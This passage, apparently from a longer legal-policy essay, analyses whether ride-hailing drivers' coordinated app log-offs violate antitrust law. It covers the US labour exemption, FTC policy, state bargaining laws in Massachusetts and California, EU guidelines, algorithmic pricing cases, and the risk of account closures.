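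A newer ruling, *Jinetes* (2022), supports drivers. Jockeys in Puerto Rico had refused to race in a dispute over pay. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that they could use the exemption even though they were contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. Lao (2026), in *Antitrust & Gig Workers*, calls this a departure from the usual reading and says it is unclear whether other courts will follow. The ruling binds federal courts in Puerto Rico and four New England states, but not those in Virginia, where Reagan National is located.

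In January 2025, the FTC took a similar view to the First Circuit. It announced, after a 3–2 vote, that it would not challenge collective action for better pay by contractors who provide labour, including ride-hailing and delivery drivers (FTC, 2025). But the statement does not bind the Justice Department, private plaintiffs or even the FTC.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the statement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected that the outgoing leadership should not announce new policy days before a change of president, but he did not discuss the law. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, still lists the statement as adopted on its page *Worker classification and protection regulation for independent contractors and gig workers*. This gives drivers some reassurance, but the FTC could change its position.

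Even if the exemption covers drivers, it may not cover a secret log-off. The FTC says the exemption protects genuine labour organisations that organise or bargain over the terms of work. The drivers in the Reagan National car park made no demands of Uber and, as far as the reports show, had no organisation. They could argue that their log-off was part of a labour dispute, because the law defines that term very broadly and they acted because of low pay. The drivers who went on strike in May 2019 had a stronger claim to the exemption because they told the companies what they wanted.

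Becoming employees would not fully protect workers who coordinate withdrawals either. American labour law generally does not protect employees who repeatedly walk out for short periods over the same demand, so an employer could dismiss them for it. Switching off the app together several times a night looks much like these walkouts.

### States that let drivers bargain

In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise while remaining contractors. The state certified the App Drivers Union to represent all drivers in the industry on 22 May 2026 (Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations, *Certification of Exclusive Bargaining Representative*, 2026). GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026) reports that the union represents about 70,000 people and that 32% of active drivers had backed it, above the 25% the law requires.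 The union therefore also bargains for many drivers who never signed up.

California passed a similar law in 2025. In May 2026, Newsday (2026) reported that campaigns to organise drivers were gaining ground in California and Illinois, but Massachusetts was the first state to recognise a drivers' union.

A state can shield such bargaining from federal antitrust law only if it clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises the result. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Seattle's 2015 ordinance letting drivers bargain over pay met neither condition and so had no immunity. Massachusetts and California should have a stronger claim to immunity because their laws come from the state and give state officials a supervising role. However, MacDonald and Ring (2026), writing for a law firm that represents employers, note that courts have not yet tested these laws.

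The union's members also gain a lawful way to pursue the aim of log-offs, so they may have less reason to use them. Drivers who secretly trigger a surge would be taking a risk if they assumed that a law about open negotiation also protects them.

### European rules for the self-employed

The EU's written protection for drivers is clearer. In September 2022 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, adopted guidelines on solo self-employed people, who have no employees and rely mainly on their own labour. Under these guidelines, Article 101 does not apply to collective agreements between such people and the digital platform they work through, if the agreements concern working conditions, including pay. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn the guidelines, but they do not bind courts.

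The guidelines also cover joint refusals to work, which the Commission regards as a possible restriction of competition but accepts where they are necessary and proportionate for negotiating a collective agreement. Drivers might therefore be allowed to stop work together during pay talks with Uber, but probably not to log off together to raise fares that evening when no talks are under way.

Some drivers may not need the guidelines, because workers who are self-employed only in name fall outside Article 101 when they bargain over pay. The EU directive on platform work makes that status easier to prove, since it presumes an employment relationship where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work.

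Australia went further than the EU by creating a general exemption for small businesses that bargain together, which drivers can use to bargain with platforms (Competition Policy International, *TechREG Gig Economy*, 2022).

### Whether authorities should pursue drivers

The case for enforcement is that contractors who withhold work together act as a cartel. Abbott (2026), in *Cartels With Benefits*, argues that they can raise prices, reduce output and shut out people willing to work for less. Abbott accepts that a platform may have too much power over pay, but thinks authorities should deal with the platform directly instead of allowing contractors to form a monopoly of their own.

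Abbott's argument is about collective bargaining, but it is stronger against log-offs. A platform that agrees to higher pay might absorb some of the cost. A log-off works by making cars scarce, so passengers pay more or wait longer even if the drivers are targeting the platform.

Abbott's evidence about what contractors want is less convincing. In a 2023 government survey, 80.3% of people whose main job was independent contracting preferred it to other arrangements. That group includes consultants and builders as well as drivers, and people who like contract work can still want to bargain together. In a 2018 survey of Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles, cited in *How Antitrust Can Uplift Workers in the Gig Economy* (Venkat, 2026), 79% wanted to join a workers' organisation.

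The case against enforcement starts from the platform's control over drivers' prices. Peterson and Steinbaum, in *Coercive Rideshare Practices*, argue that platforms set these prices as an employer would while avoiding an employer's duties. They think this also keeps fares high. Suppose Uber takes 40% of each fare, a rival takes 20%, and a driver wants $12 for a trip. The driver would need to charge $20 on Uber but only $15 on the rival, which could draw passengers to the rival. Because the platforms set the fares, drivers cannot do this, and a platform gains little by cutting its commission. Peterson and Steinbaum regard the result as tacit collusion between platforms.

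The argument is plausible, but they do not measure how much fares would fall if drivers set them. Steinbaum was also a consultant to a group investigating the industry at the time.

Passengers and drivers have both cited drivers' contractor status in price-fixing claims against the platforms. In a 2016 lawsuit against Uber's founder Travis Kalanick, a passenger argued that drivers who are independent businesses should compete on price, and that Uber's algorithm was fixing prices among them (Fisher Phillips' *Antitrust Claims*). An arbitrator later ruled for Uber. In a 2022 case against Uber and Lyft, drivers similarly argued that real contractors would set their own fares (JURIST's *Uber and Lyft drivers file class-action lawsuit to block price fixing* (2022)).

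*Bridging the Coasean Divide* describes an apparent dilemma for Uber. If its drivers are independent, it is running a huge price-fixing scheme, and if they are employees, it owes them benefits. Changes in both competition and labour law have allowed companies like Uber to avoid both consequences.

It seems unfair to treat drivers as competitors when they act together but not when a platform sets one price for all of them. That is a good reason to let drivers bargain openly or set their own fares, but a weaker defence of secret log-offs, because passengers bear much of the harm and have no say in the dispute.

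### How authorities treat pricing software

Authorities have been much more active against companies that share pricing software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data to recommend current rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. Morrison Foerster reports that the department also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court let a group of states continue their case against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia obtained further settlements.

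Calder-Wang and Kim's study could not infer an agreement from rents. An advantage of restricting data is that checking whether RealPage still uses the forbidden data does not require that inference. But data limits would not stop drivers from coordinating, because they do so by voice or message.

Customers of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to one pricing platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that these allegations were enough to suggest an agreement and let the lawsuit continue, though the customers still have to prove their claims. In a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, another appeals court ruled in 2025 that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same software.

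An app that told drivers when to log off, or organised couriers' shifts as Sigg and colleagues suggest, could create similar evidence against its users. If each user knew that competitors were receiving and following the same instructions, their choices would be hard to describe as independent.

In the September 2026 speech, Glad advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go" and whether a pricing tool pools competitors' non-public information. Glad also told them to report possible wrongdoing before finishing an internal investigation, because another company or an employee might report it first. This advice concerns existing law and does not ban pricing algorithms.

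California has gone further with AB 325, which took effect in 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. It also lets plaintiffs bring a state antitrust case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes it easier to sue over parallel conduct, though plaintiffs must still prove an agreement to win.

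In one of the first cases under the law, drivers allege that the operators of more than 1,700 petrol stations shared confidential data through one pricing tool, and that this raised prices by up to 22 cents a gallon (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026).

The European Commission can sometimes act against tacit collusion without proving an agreement. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold together. The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, explain that tacit coordination alone can create this collective dominance. The companies must be able to reach a common understanding, notice when one of them departs from it, and expect a response that makes departing unprofitable. Rivals and customers must also be unable to undermine the arrangement.

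The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely used Article 102 this way but expects that algorithms may lead to more such findings. It says algorithms can make competitors' conduct easier to observe, and that those supplied by platforms may help even very different companies coordinate. Tacit coordination would still not be illegal in itself, since companies may lawfully hold a dominant position as long as they don't abuse it. The guidelines mainly cover conduct that shuts out competitors, although the Commission says the same principles for establishing dominance apply to excessive prices.

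Airport drivers would be unlikely to meet the conditions for collective dominance, because they are numerous, cannot easily monitor each other and cannot keep newcomers out. Two or three large ride-hailing platforms with similar algorithms would fit those conditions much better.

### Enforcement and account closures

Authorities in the United States and the EU appear to have taken no public enforcement action against drivers for coordinated log-offs. They may have opened investigations that ended without charges and were never made public. The lack of public cases also does not make log-offs legally safe. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, noted in 2025 that antitrust law had been used against truckers and jockeys who organised.

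Recent FTC action on gig work has targeted companies. In February 2026 Walmart agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims by the FTC and 11 states that it had deceived delivery drivers about base pay, bonuses and tips (FoodNavigator-USA, *FTC weighs rules on grocery delivery fees, pricing transparency*, 2026).

On 28 October 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into how companies including Uber, Lyft and DoorDash use personal data to set prices and pay. KSL's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* reports that the agency wants to know whether pay depends on factors such as a worker's phone use or history of accepting jobs. The inquiry does not allege that any of the companies broke the law. Its findings could matter for log-offs, although these are not its subject. If two drivers in the same car park get different offers for the same trip, a group of drivers will find it harder to agree on a target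 like $13.

Drivers are much more likely to lose their accounts than to face prosecution. Uber can close accounts under its own terms without proving an agreement in court. It could therefore close the account of a driver who acted alone and broke no competition law, or fail to notice a driver who joined an illegal agreement.

The penalties differ too. An individual convicted under the Sherman Act faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, but only after a trial with a high standard of proof. A driver whose account is closed loses only that source of income, but the loss can be immediate and the evidence may be no better than the screens described earlier. The EU directive on platform work adds some protection by requiring that a human make the decision and that the platform give written reasons.
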